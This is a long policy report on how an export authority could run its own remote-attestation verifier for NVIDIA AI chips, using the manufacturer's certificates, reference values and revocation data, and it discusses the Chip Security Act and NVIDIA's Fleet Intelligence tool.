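# Regulator-run verification of AI chips using only the manufacturer's published certificates and reference values

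## How a chip proves its identity and state, and who checks the proof

Remote attestation lets a device prove its identity and state to a distant party with signed statements. Cloud companies use it to assure customers that a rented machine is genuine and runs the correct software. The advanced chips that train and run AI models, many of them graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA, can also attest to their identity and state. Each has its own secret key, which it can use to sign a report on its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

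In commercial use, the chip's owner or a cloud customer typically decides whether to believe the report, often with help from a service that the chipmaker runs. In regulator-run verification, an export authority or a treaty body uses its own software to decide. The chipmaker's only role is to publish certificates that identify its chips, the values that its firmware should produce, and notices withdrawing certificates.

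Export authorities want this evidence because chips are smuggled and the usual checks are easy to fool. NVIDIA's chief executive conceded to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with the company's chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Physical inspections can also be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment that year of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to stand in for real ones already shipped to China. The paper suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation of a powered-on chip as confirmation, since attestation relies on a key inside the chip that is much harder to copy than a sticker.

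### The cryptography

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern function, so the hash can identify the file. In attestation, a measurement is a hash, recorded by the chip, of a piece of firmware or configuration.

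A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The holder of the private key uses it to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the message. If someone alters the message afterwards, the check fails. A successful check doesn't identify the holder, because a public key is only a number.

A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder. The verifier (the party or software doing the checking) checks the signature with another key, which has its own certificate, and so on up a certificate chain. The chain ends in the manufacturer's root certificate, which the verifier must obtain and accept in advance. For NVIDIA GPUs, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU, and the other three, including the root, come from NVIDIA's driver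 on the host computer. The verifier discards that copy of the root and uses its own. Otherwise, anyone who controlled the host could invent a root certificate, build a matching chain beneath it, and pass off a fake as genuine.

The last part of the proof is the nonce, a fresh random number that the chip must include in what it signs. Without one, an operator could record a good report, sell the chip, and replay the report a year later. Nobody can sign a number that doesn't exist yet, so a report containing the right nonce must have been signed after the nonce was generated.

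### One attestation from start to finish

The standard account of the procedure is RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's protocols, published it in 2023. The document covers any device, from phones to routers, and prescribes no particular message format.

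Measurement begins when the device powers on, before anyone requests proof. A program could report a false hash of itself, so each stage of the start-up measures the next before handing over control. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader (the program that starts the rest), and the bootloader measures the core of the operating system. No earlier stage measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to rely on someone's assurance about it, normally the manufacturer's.

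Now suppose that an export authority has licensed a data centre abroad to hold 1,000 GPUs, and wants to check one of them.

1. The authority's verifier generates a nonce, notes the time, and sends the nonce to the data centre.
2. Software on the host computer passes the nonce to the chip. The chip signs the nonce together with its measurements. The signed statement is the evidence.
3. The host sends the evidence back, along with the chip's certificates. The host's operator can delay the evidence or refuse to send it, but can't edit it without breaking the signature.
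4. The verifier checks the certificate chain up to its own copy of the root, and looks for any revocation, the manufacturer's notice that a certificate is no longer good. It then checks the signature on the evidence and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the manufacturer's reference values, the hashes to expect from each firmware or driver version. It does so under an appraisal policy, the rules for deciding which evidence passes.
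6. The verifier signs its verdict, the attestation result. A licensing officer reads the result and acts on it, perhaps by closing the check, perhaps by sending an inspector.

Step 5 leaves more room for judgement than it seems to. *Remote Attestation Procedures (RATS) Endorsements* (Thaler, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), an October 2026 draft that updates RFC 9334, distinguishes a device's actual state from its reference state. The actual state has one value per item for a given device at a given moment. The reference state can hold many values, allowed or disallowed, and the appraisal policy governs how to match the two. For example, a manufacturer might list ten genuine firmware versions, and an authority might accept only the latest three.

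### Who does what

RFC 9334 assigns this work to a set of roles, and the report's subject is easiest to state in terms of who holds them.

| Role | Task | Holder in a regulator-run design |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence | The chip |
| Endorser | Vouches for the chip with endorsements, such as its identity certificate | The manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Publishes reference values | The manufacturer |
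| Verifier | Appraises evidence and issues attestation results | The authority's software |
| Verifier owner | Sets the appraisal policy | The authority |
| Relying party | Acts on attestation results | A licensing officer or inspector |

(There is a seventh, the relying party owner, who sets the rules for what the officer does with a result. Here that is the authority again.)

One organisation may hold several of these roles. NVIDIA certifies its chips, hosts the reference values, and runs a remote service that appraises evidence and signs the results, as its *Architecture Overview* sets out. That arrangement is sensible for a cloud customer, who depends on NVIDIA's engineering anyway and mostly worries about the cloud company. An export authority, however, would be taking verdicts about exported chips from the company that makes and sells them.

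In the regulator-run design, the manufacturer remains the endorser and reference value provider, and the authority takes on every other role. The draft by Thaler and colleagues supports the most important part of this division by giving the verifier owner the final say on the appraisal policy, though manufacturers may offer hints on how to compare evidence with reference values.

In principle, the authority could also partly do without the manufacturer as endorser. Birkholz and colleagues allow a verifier to store a list of individual devices' keys instead of relying on an endorser's certificates. But someone must first establish that each key belongs on the list, either by asking the endorser or by analyzing the security of that specific device, so certificates are the practical choice for mass-produced chips.

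### Two routes for the result

An attestation result can reach the relying party in two ways, and RFC 9334 names both after paperwork.

In the passport model, the device sends evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to whoever asks, as a traveller shows a passport. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for protected computing on CPUs and GPUs, follows the first half of this process, in that the verifier returns its result to the machine that supplied the evidence. In the background-check model, the device gives its evidence to the relying party, who forwards it unread to the verifier and receives the result directly, much as an employer checks a candidate by calling former employers.

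Birkholz and colleagues leave the choice between the background-check and passport models to the use case. For an authority enforcing its own licences, the background-check model looks clearly better, because the officer decides when to check, sends a nonce at that moment and gets the answer straight back. Under the passport model, the data centre's operator holds the result and chooses when to show it. The operator can't forge a result, but a genuine one from March won't reveal that the chip was sold in April. An expiry date limits how old a result can be, but a chip can still be sold before its result expires.

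The background check is also simpler here than in the general case. The officer and the verifier belong to the same authority, so evidence can go directly to the verifier rather than through the officer, and RFC 9334 explicitly allows one machine to perform both functions.

A passport, meaning a verification result that the device carries, is useful when an outsider such as another country's customs service needs the result. RFC 9334 describes a combined approach in which the relying party runs a background check for its own purposes, then gives the result to the device to present elsewhere. An authority could issue such results with a short expiry date and still base its own decisions on direct background checks.

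### What a passing result establishes

A passed check supports only the claims that a particular key signed the report, that the report lists particular firmware, and that the signing took place at about a particular time. Each claim needs a qualification.

The key identifies the chip only if it has never left the chip. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the device's key protection, or the factory process that installs the keys, can forge evidence. The protection needed depends on the attacker. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares the attestation now sold for cloud security with what would withstand a state that physically possesses the chips, and judges the gap substantial but narrowing.

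The firmware claim covers the firmware and configuration that the chip measured, but not the work the chip is doing. A chip training a weather model and a chip training a weapons model could have identical measurements.

"About this time" needs some arithmetic. If the verifier sends a nonce at noon and appraises the evidence four seconds later, the signature is at most four seconds old. The measurements inside may be far older, since the chip may have taken them when it started up. RFC 9334 gives a test for the age of a measured value:

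(time of appraisal − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < threshold

The first bracket is the difference between two times on the verifier's clock, and the second is the difference between two times on the chip's clock, so the two clocks need not agree. For a chip that started up twenty days ago, the sum is twenty days and four seconds. But the second bracket comes from the chip, so the verifier can use it only if the verifier's owner trusts the chip's measurement of the delay.

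### What it leaves open

A smuggled chip with its key intact and approved firmware loaded will pass all the checks described so far, because it is still a genuine chip. Birkholz and colleagues make the same point about a company that wants to admit only the healthy laptops it owns, since a manufacturer's certificate can't distinguish those from other healthy laptops of the same make. An export authority therefore needs its own record of which chips it licensed, to whom, and for which site.

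The signature also doesn't show where the chip is. Avellar and Grunewald describe an add-on that times the chip's signed replies to servers at known locations. This is one way to meet the requirement in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress. The add-on builds on attestation, but the information about location comes from the timing.

Attestation also doesn't show who is using the chip. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A chip rented out this way can still be in its licensed rack and running the correct firmware. Avellar and Grunewald treat the identity of users and the purpose of their work as separate problems, with separate remedies such as customer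 checks and audits of what cloud companies provide to whom.

A chip can't sign anything while it is in a crate. Huang told the senators that computers with NVIDIA's chips often sat boxed at data centres for weeks or months before anyone set them up. The Korea Times reports that NVIDIA came to suspect of one customer that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Even a perfect verifier can't check a chip that its holder keeps unplugged or never declares. More elaborate schemes have the same limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic in and out of a data centre to catch undeclared work on known machines, but puts the prevention of undeclared machines outside its scope.

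The remedies here are physical and administrative. Ansari rates inspections of data centres and storage sites as deployable today, and a registry that tracks each chip from factory to destruction as feasible in the near term. The registry would also let the authority identify chips that don't respond. If its records put 1,000 GPUs at a site and only 940 respond, it knows which 60 to ask about.

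## Deciding which checks the regulator runs itself

An export authority can choose how much of the appraisal to do itself. It can read the manufacturer's summaries, or it can judge every chip with its own software and its own copies of the manufacturer's files. Most products on sale fall somewhere in between, and their names don't reliably show where. It helps to ask who sees the evidence, who could change a verdict, and what stops working if the manufacturer's servers go down.

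### Four arrangements

Suppose again that the authority has licensed 1,000 GPUs to a data centre abroad.

The regulator does the least work if it lets the manufacturer check the chips and report the results, perhaps in a monthly letter stating that all 1,000 passed. But the company keeps the evidence, so the regulator can't recheck the results, and anyone at the company who handles the report can change a fail to a pass or leave out a customer they would rather not report. The checks and reports also stop if the company's servers go down.

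The authority gets more if it accepts signed verdicts from the manufacturer's service, one for each chip. The data centre's operator can't edit a signed verdict on the way, and the authority can add its own rules, such as refusing a chip whose verdict lists an old driver. But the signature only shows that the service issued the verdict. If the service passes a bad chip, through a bug or on somebody's instruction, the signature will still be valid. The manufacturer sees all the evidence, but the authority has to arrange to receive a copy. During an outage, the service can't issue new verdicts, though existing ones stay valid until they expire.

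With live lookups, the authority's own software appraises the evidence but requests reference values and certificate status from the manufacturer during each check. The manufacturer no longer sees the evidence, but it does see the queries, and a query about a chip's own certificate reveals which chip the authority is checking and when. The manufacturer could also change a verdict by giving this authority a different answer from the one it gives everyone else. During an outage, the authority must either postpone its verdicts or issue them without the lookup, which would give anyone with a revoked certificate a reason to block the connection.

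The authority can avoid live queries by appraising chips against its own dated copies of the manufacturer's published files. The manufacturer then sees only occasional downloads. It can still influence verdicts, but only through published files, which the authority keeps and can compare with other people's copies. The authority can also rerun last year's appraisal with last year's files, and should get the same verdict.

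During an outage, these checks rely on copies that become increasingly out of date. If the copies are ten days old and 40 of the 1,000 chips run firmware released since they were made, those 40 chips come back as unknown and need further checking. The other 960 get their verdicts as usual, but the regulator will miss any certificate the manufacturer has revoked during those ten days.

(Moving the appraisal in-house also moves the opportunity to cheat. An official could pass a favoured exporter's chips, so the authority's own verdicts need auditing too.)

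### Where existing services fall

NVIDIA's own remote service, the Remote Attestation Service, issues signed verdicts in the form of tokens.

Intel Trust Authority, a cloud service from the processor maker Intel, handles evidence from Intel's processors and NVIDIA's GPUs in a single request, but by default it appraises only the processor. It forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, checks the certificate on the token that comes back, and puts NVIDIA's claims inside its own signed token. A regulator relying on that token would therefore have only NVIDIA's appraisal of the GPU, although Intel's documentation calls the two companies' services independent verifiers (Intel, 2026).

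Intel's service depends on NVIDIA's, so it returns no token if NVIDIA's is unavailable, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. A request without an NVIDIA access key has no guarantee of service and may hit traffic limits. Each request can cover at most eight GPUs, so checking 1,000 would take at least 125 requests.

When Intel's Python client checks a GPU alone, it generates the nonce itself. That is fine for a customer testing a rented machine, but at a licensed site the client would run on the operator's computer, and an operator who controls the nonce can replay an old report. So the regulator has to supply the nonce and check that the same one comes back.

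NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a program that collects and appraises the evidence on the user's side, querying NVIDIA live for reference values and certificate status. "Local" means local to whoever operates the GPU, so if an authority asked a data centre to run the program and send in the result, the operator would be appraising its own evidence. The authority should have the evidence collected at the site but appraise it on its own machine. Intel also offers a local option, which removes the forwarded request but still gets all its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

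Trust Outpost, which NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes as an on-premises system for large deployments, is the closest product to the authority keeping its own copies. It caches reference values and revocation data, and NVIDIA recommends it for sites with no outside connection. But the authority would still be running NVIDIA's software, and it would need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it, so the company could refuse or set terms. A cache is also designed to answer the next query quickly, not to preserve the old files an authority needs to defend old verdicts.

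| Service | Who appraises the GPU | Needed from NVIDIA during a check | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service | NVIDIA | The verdict | Signed verdicts |
| Intel Trust Authority, default | NVIDIA | The verdict | Signed verdicts |
| Intel Trust Authority, local option | Intel's customer or Intel, with a locally deployed verifier | Reference values and certificate status | Live lookups |
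| NVIDIA local verifier | Whoever runs the program | Reference values and certificate status | Live lookups |
| NVIDIA Trust Outpost | The customer, with NVIDIA's software | Nothing while the cache is current | Between live lookups and own copies |

### How Intel gave up the last word on SGX

Intel has already made this kind of change with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of some of its processors that shields small regions of memory from the rest of the machine and lets them attest to the code inside. At first, anyone who received SGX evidence had to send it to Intel's attestation service and wait for a signed result. The chips used a signature scheme that hid which chip had signed, and outsiders depended on Intel to complete the check.

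In 2018 Intel introduced an alternative for data centres. Processors that supported it had individual certificates and used ordinary signatures. Intel published the certificates, the revocation lists and the security versions it considered current, along with open-source software for caching these files and appraising evidence against them. Customers who had no internet connection during the check, or who wanted to make the decision themselves, no longer had to ask Intel for a verdict. Microsoft's cloud now appraises SGX evidence with its own service. Intel shut down the old attestation service in April 2025.

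A chipmaker can therefore stop issuing verdicts, keep publishing certificates and reference values, and leave the appraisal to others. The precedent is weaker evidence that a government office could do the appraisal, because the companies that took it over were cloud providers with large security teams, and Intel wrote much of the software they use. The change was also slow. The old service closed about seven years after the new method arrived.

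An authority checking NVIDIA's GPUs would have less to build, because the chips already have individual certificates and NVIDIA runs services that supply reference values and revocation data. The authority would mainly need to add a verifier and an archive.

### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence requirement

For export control, though, NVIDIA is promoting its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the tool at neoclouds (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The company introduced it in 2025, and it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA will also keep checking customers'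 sites after shipment.

NVIDIA offers the tool for free, as a managed service and as an open-source project, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Customers can also use it to map their fleets and monitor their machines' health. Bloomberg described the wider overhaul as a shift from NVIDIA's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

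Fleet Intelligence may not be able to attest every chip an authority wants to check. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a report in Tech Times that NVIDIA supports attestation only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. That would exclude the older Hopper generation, including the H100. Yet Intel's documentation lists the H100 among the GPUs that can attest through NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. An authority with its own verifier might be able to check chips that Fleet Intelligence can't, if the operator turns on the confidential-computing mode that Intel's software needs.

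Voltgrid News also reports that NVIDIA has given no start date, no list of covered models, and no consequence for an operator that refuses. NVIDIA hasn't given the size of its whole fleet either, so nobody can tell what share of it 100,000 is. It is unclear whether BIS would get any data outside an audit.

A regulator would also want to know what an auditor would receive. If BIS gets a customer's records or a summary from the tool, the manufacturer is reporting on its own chips, and the operator can also influence the report. If BIS can send its own nonce and keep the signed evidence, the same chips could support a fully independent check with no new hardware.

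BIS has some leverage to ask for the evidence. Martin reports that rules BIS issued in November require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server seller International Computer Concepts, called the new compliance work "another hurdle" but told Martin that his firm would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if that helped get approvals. Sellers seeking approvals would probably agree to send evidence to a government verifier too.

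### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is considering a law that would require some form of checking. The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dates from 8 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the committee's approval of the bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* reports the vote as 42–0.

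The bill's House sponsor has since revised the text. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version dated 28 June as an addition to the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad, one that allows reliable verification of whether the chip has gone illegally to a country of concern. The Secretary could accept any of these:

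- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations by an American-headquartered company, or another that the Secretary considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server;
- any other method that the Secretary finds can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip.

("Attestation" in this list means a company's statement about its stock. A chip's signed report would have to come in under one of the last two items.)

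The text does not require anyone to run a verifier. The Secretary *may* verify a chip's ownership and location in any manner the Secretary considers appropriate, and *may* keep a register of chips with their locations and current users. The final rule may, but need not, require reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a critic of the bill, the 2025 version would have required exporters to notify BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in an unauthorised place or that someone had tampered with it.

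An authority that wanted its own verifier would be allowed to build one but not required to. It might also struggle to get the manufacturer's certificates and reference values. The Secretary could demand information from anyone involved in designing, making or selling a chip, including "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms", and that might cover these files. But the power exists to maintain the register, and a manufacturer's lawyers could argue that appraisal falls outside that purpose. It would be safer to name the files in the rule or in the conditions of each licence.

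The June text also lets the Secretary limit the verification requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that passed the committee as requiring verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June wording requires it to the extent consistent with the Secretary's own recommendations to Congress, so cautious recommendations would narrow the requirement. The Secretary could also waive requirements that burden American competitiveness, after meeting further conditions and giving Congress 30 days' notice.

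Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the audits are only required to be periodic, so an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the hardware first. The objection is sound, but remote attestation partly answers it because a verifier can send a nonce at any hour of any day, at almost no cost.

In early December 2026 the Act was still a proposal. The House advanced its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In mid-November, Rehman described the chip measure as still under negotiation, with the final defence text due in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico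 on the endorsement but doesn't name the bills.

Scott's committee questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the same day. In the opening statement that Hendrix transcribed, Scott asked whether such companies could handle America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Huang maintained that NVIDIA had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. Lutnick's department would make most of the choices the Act leaves open.

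### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's own engineers may disagree. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". This is Foster's memory of a conversation with no written record, and NVIDIA didn't respond to a request to confirm it.

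Cost looks like a weak objection to location checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A firmware update for the checks might cost less than a million dollars, and running them would take 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate (CBO 2026) puts the cost of the bill's mandate on private companies below the statutory threshold.

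Security is a more serious worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the chips in American and allied computers would contain the same mechanism, so a flaw in it would expose them too. It cites the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A year later, a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the chip.

The Center was writing about the 2025 bill, which required officials to study ways of modifying the functions of illicitly acquired chips. Under Huizenga's later text, the Act can't be read as an order to require kill switches, or location features that need physical changes to the chip, so the Clipper comparison is much weaker. It is weaker still against a regulator-run verifier, because the verifier relies on a signing function the chips already have, and adding it at the authority's end doesn't create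 a new way into the chip.

The Center's doubts about location data are better founded. Operators can spoof some location methods, and even an accurate location may be hard to interpret, since a chip in Singapore might belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company. The authority can also use its own register of chips to tell these cases apart.

Tracking chips could also reduce sales, because foreign buyers who dislike it might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although Transformer described those suppliers in 2025 as still far behind in quality and scale. Government verification could make buyers more reluctant, because a foreign data centre would send signed reports to an American agency instead of to its supplier. The reports cover identity and firmware, not customers' work, but that may not reassure buyers. Huizenga's text at least requires the Secretary to explain how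 the rules would apply in countries that restrict the movement of data.

### Should the manufacturer do the appraising?

Even someone who supports all of this could want NVIDIA to do the appraisal. NVIDIA designed the evidence and sees it from a large fleet, so it is best placed to know whether an odd measurement is an attack or harmless. The formats also keep changing. In its documentation, Intel marks the older way of submitting a single GPU's evidence as deprecated and warns customers about a new token structure. Each such change could break a government's verifier, or cause it to misread good evidence and put a lawful company under suspicion.

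NVIDIA can also act faster. If its engineers discover a flaw, they can tighten the company's service the same day, before telling anyone outside, while a regulator working from published files has to wait for publication. Cost also favors relying on NVIDIA, because Fleet Intelligence is free and already running. Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and an engineer assigned to maintain a verifier is unavailable to trace shell companies.

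A sceptic could also question whether the regulator gains anything by doing the appraisal itself. It has to trust NVIDIA's certificates whoever does it, and if NVIDIA were willing to lie about verdicts, it could lie about certificates instead.

But some of those lies would be much easier than others. NVIDIA certifies a chip when it makes it, generally before anyone knows where the chip will end up, and its other customers rely on the same certificates. It would issue a verdict years later, knowing which customer owned the chip and how much that customer spends. Issuing a few lenient verdicts would be much easier than corrupting an identity system that the whole cloud industry uses, and outsiders would be far less likely to notice.

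NVIDIA's record on smuggling is a reason for the regulator to be careful about relying on the company's verdicts. Transformer quotes Huang as saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He had changed his answer by the December 2026 hearing. He may have been sincere both times, and neither statement suggests that NVIDIA falsified a check. But a seller can be slow to notice a problem among its own customers, and a regulator that relies on the seller's verdicts will be slow to notice it too.

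The arguments from expertise and speed have practical answers. NVIDIA can give the authority test evidence before a format changes and warn it privately of urgent flaws. NVIDIA can also keep running its own verification service, which would give the authority a second result to compare with its own. Any disagreement would be worth investigating, whichever side was wrong.

A limited budget is a stronger objection, because most of the cost of a verifier comes from building and maintaining it, however few chips it checks. An authority that can't afford one yet can accept NVIDIA's signed verdicts for now, as long as it sends its own nonces and keeps the raw evidence, along with dated copies of the certificates, reference values and revocation notices. Once it has a verifier, it can use these records to appraise those chips itself, which it couldn't do with the verdicts alone.

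## Obtaining the manufacturer's certificates, reference values and revocation notices

An authority that wants to appraise NVIDIA's GPUs on its own machine must first collect:

- root and intermediate certificates, both for the chips and for the files of reference values, which can have a root of their own;
- signed reference values for every firmware and driver version that a licensed chip might run;
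- revocation data for both sets of certificates;
- documentation of what each measurement covers.

The documentation is the easiest to neglect because the software runs without it. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a programmer describes loading a modified copy of NVIDIA's driver and finding that the "driver" measurements still passed. According to a reply, those measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation doesn't directly check the driver program on the host computer. An inspector who saw "driver verified" on a screen could easily think that it does.

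Documentation also prevents false alarms. NVIDIA repairs some Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off faulty memory channels, which changes the chip's measurements. Under five older driver versions, a repaired GPU can fail attestation although nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA published an advisory that explains the failures and recommends a newer driver. An authority that missed the advisory might open an investigation into a lawful data centre.

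### NVIDIA's reference value service

NVIDIA publishes reference values through an online service, in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. The company expects outsiders to write software that uses such files, at least for its networking products. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the company as the endorser and reference value provider, and says that this helps others build custom verifiers.

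A wiki page from an IETF working group shows how the service looked to an outsider in April 2025, using the manifest for an NVIDIA network card, the ConnectX-7, as its example.

1. The user requests a list of every manifest available. The reply is a series of names, such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 for one driver version on the Hopper generation's GH100 chip, with the date of the last update.
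2. The user requests one manifest by name. The reply contains the manifest, its format, its date and a hash. The hash will catch a corrupted download, but anyone who could replace the file could replace the hash too, so the authority has to check the signature.
3. The user unpacks the manifest. This one has five entries, four of them hashes and the other a four-byte number.
4. The user follows a link inside the manifest to the signer's certificate, which is valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039. The certificate contains two further addresses, for checking its revocation status by live query or by downloaded list.

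The signer's certificate chains to an intermediate certificate for the product, and then to a root for this whole family of manifests. NVIDIA publishes the intermediate and the root on a web page. The revocation check is important because the signer's certificate is valid for so long. If somebody stole the signing key in 2027, a verifier that skipped the check could accept forged reference values for another twelve years.

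Checking a GPU requires two manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* describes the manifests for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs as XML files that include the signer's certificates. The manifest for the ConnectX-7 network card uses CoRIM, a compact binary format that the IETF was still drafting when NVIDIA adopted it. To check both the GPUs and the network cards, the authority's software has to read both formats.

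### Defects, and what NVIDIA has fixed

The IETF page found several defects. Most concern the ConnectX-7 manifest, but the lack of caching instructions affects the whole service.

| Defect in April 2025 | What NVIDIA has documented since |
|---|---|
| One entry had no documentation for this card | A version number for the set of measurements, in firmware released after April 2025 |
| Entries had no product identifier | A device identifier, in the same firmware, as an extra measured value |
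| Replies had no instructions on how long to cache them | No change in release notes up to August 2025 |
| The signer's certificate was behind a link deep in the file | The same link |
| The file had outer labels that a newer draft of CoRIM had dropped | Files that still follow the older draft |

The undocumented entry, entry 1, could have caused wrong verdicts. It probably meant "version 1.0.0", based on the documentation for another NVIDIA card. In the tables NVIDIA now publishes, the version number is entry 6, and entry 1 is a hash of hardware settings fixed by fuses and straps. A verifier that matched entries by position could compare a four-byte number with a 64-byte hash and wrongly fail the card.

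Without product identifiers, software has to rely on the original file names to sort entries by product when many manifests are stored together. NVIDIA's new device identifier should help, though it isn't quite the label reported missing on the IETF page.

The authority has to decide for itself how long it can rely on a cached copy. NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service's change log, mentions better performance and new filters but not caching.

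NVIDIA has also extended the CoRIM format beyond the ConnectX-7, the only product that used it in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, in an edition later than March 2026, adds the ConnectX-8, the ConnectX-9 and the BlueField-3.

The published values have gaps. NVIDIA states that its manifests include only the measurements that affect a device's security, yet they leave out the hash of fuses and straps, which NVIDIA lists in its tables as "IC Security Parameters". The settings may legitimately vary between cards, but NVIDIA could then publish the permitted values. For now, an authority can only record the hash at a card's first check and look for changes later. NVIDIA also provides the reference values for some hashes in the ConnectX-7's certificates only "upon request".

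NVIDIA plans to have future ConnectX-7 firmware report whether anyone has applied a debugging or customer-support token since the last restart, which would be useful to a regulator. NVIDIA will also publish the expected value, which is all zeros.

### Access keys and licence terms

The service has become less open since the IETF page described it. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 users would need an access key tied to an account, and that requests without one would be much slower. Anyone can still request the list of manifests without logging in, according to NVIDIA's *Get RIM IDs*, but NVIDIA's current instructions for downloading a manifest include a key.

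Ten days before that date, NVIDIA changed how programs must present their keys and said the new method was incompatible with the old one. A government's nightly download would have failed if nobody had noticed the change in time.

The licence terms are a bigger worry. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* allows users without an enterprise licence to use the services and software only to develop a confidential-computing service, which an export authority checking chips isn't doing. NVIDIA may never object, but an exporter contesting a failed check could easily argue that the authority had no right to the files.

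### Live queries or downloaded lists

A verifier can learn that a manufacturer has revoked a certificate in two standard ways. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the verifier sends the manufacturer the certificate's serial number and receives a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". With a certificate revocation list (CRL), the verifier downloads a signed list of revoked serial numbers and searches it for the certificate's number.

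NVIDIA documents an OCSP service for its GPUs. According to the service's change log, it has covered the certificates for the H100 itself and for its driver and VBIOS manifests since July 2023.

A live query about a chip's own certificate identifies the chip, whereas one about a manifest's signer reveals little because many chips share the same manifest. NVIDIA states in its privacy notice that it collects users' IP addresses and the certificates that uniquely identify their GPUs, to provide the service and for security and troubleshooting. An access key would also link each query to the authority's account. If the authority suddenly queried 60 chips belonging to one customer, NVIDIA could infer that the customer was under suspicion, and an employee could warn the customer.

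The authority can hide its suspicions by querying every licensed chip on a fixed daily schedule. NVIDIA would then learn which chips are on the register, but not which ones the authority is worried about.

Live replies can also be out of date. NVIDIA's published example, from September 2024, is valid for 24 hours. Anyone who controls the connection could record a "good" reply and replay it until it expires, even if NVIDIA revoked the certificate in the meantime. A nonce prevents this, as it does for the chip's evidence, but NVIDIA's sample command switches off both the nonce and the check of the reply's signature. That is harmless in a demonstration, but a working verifier that used the same command could accept forged replies.

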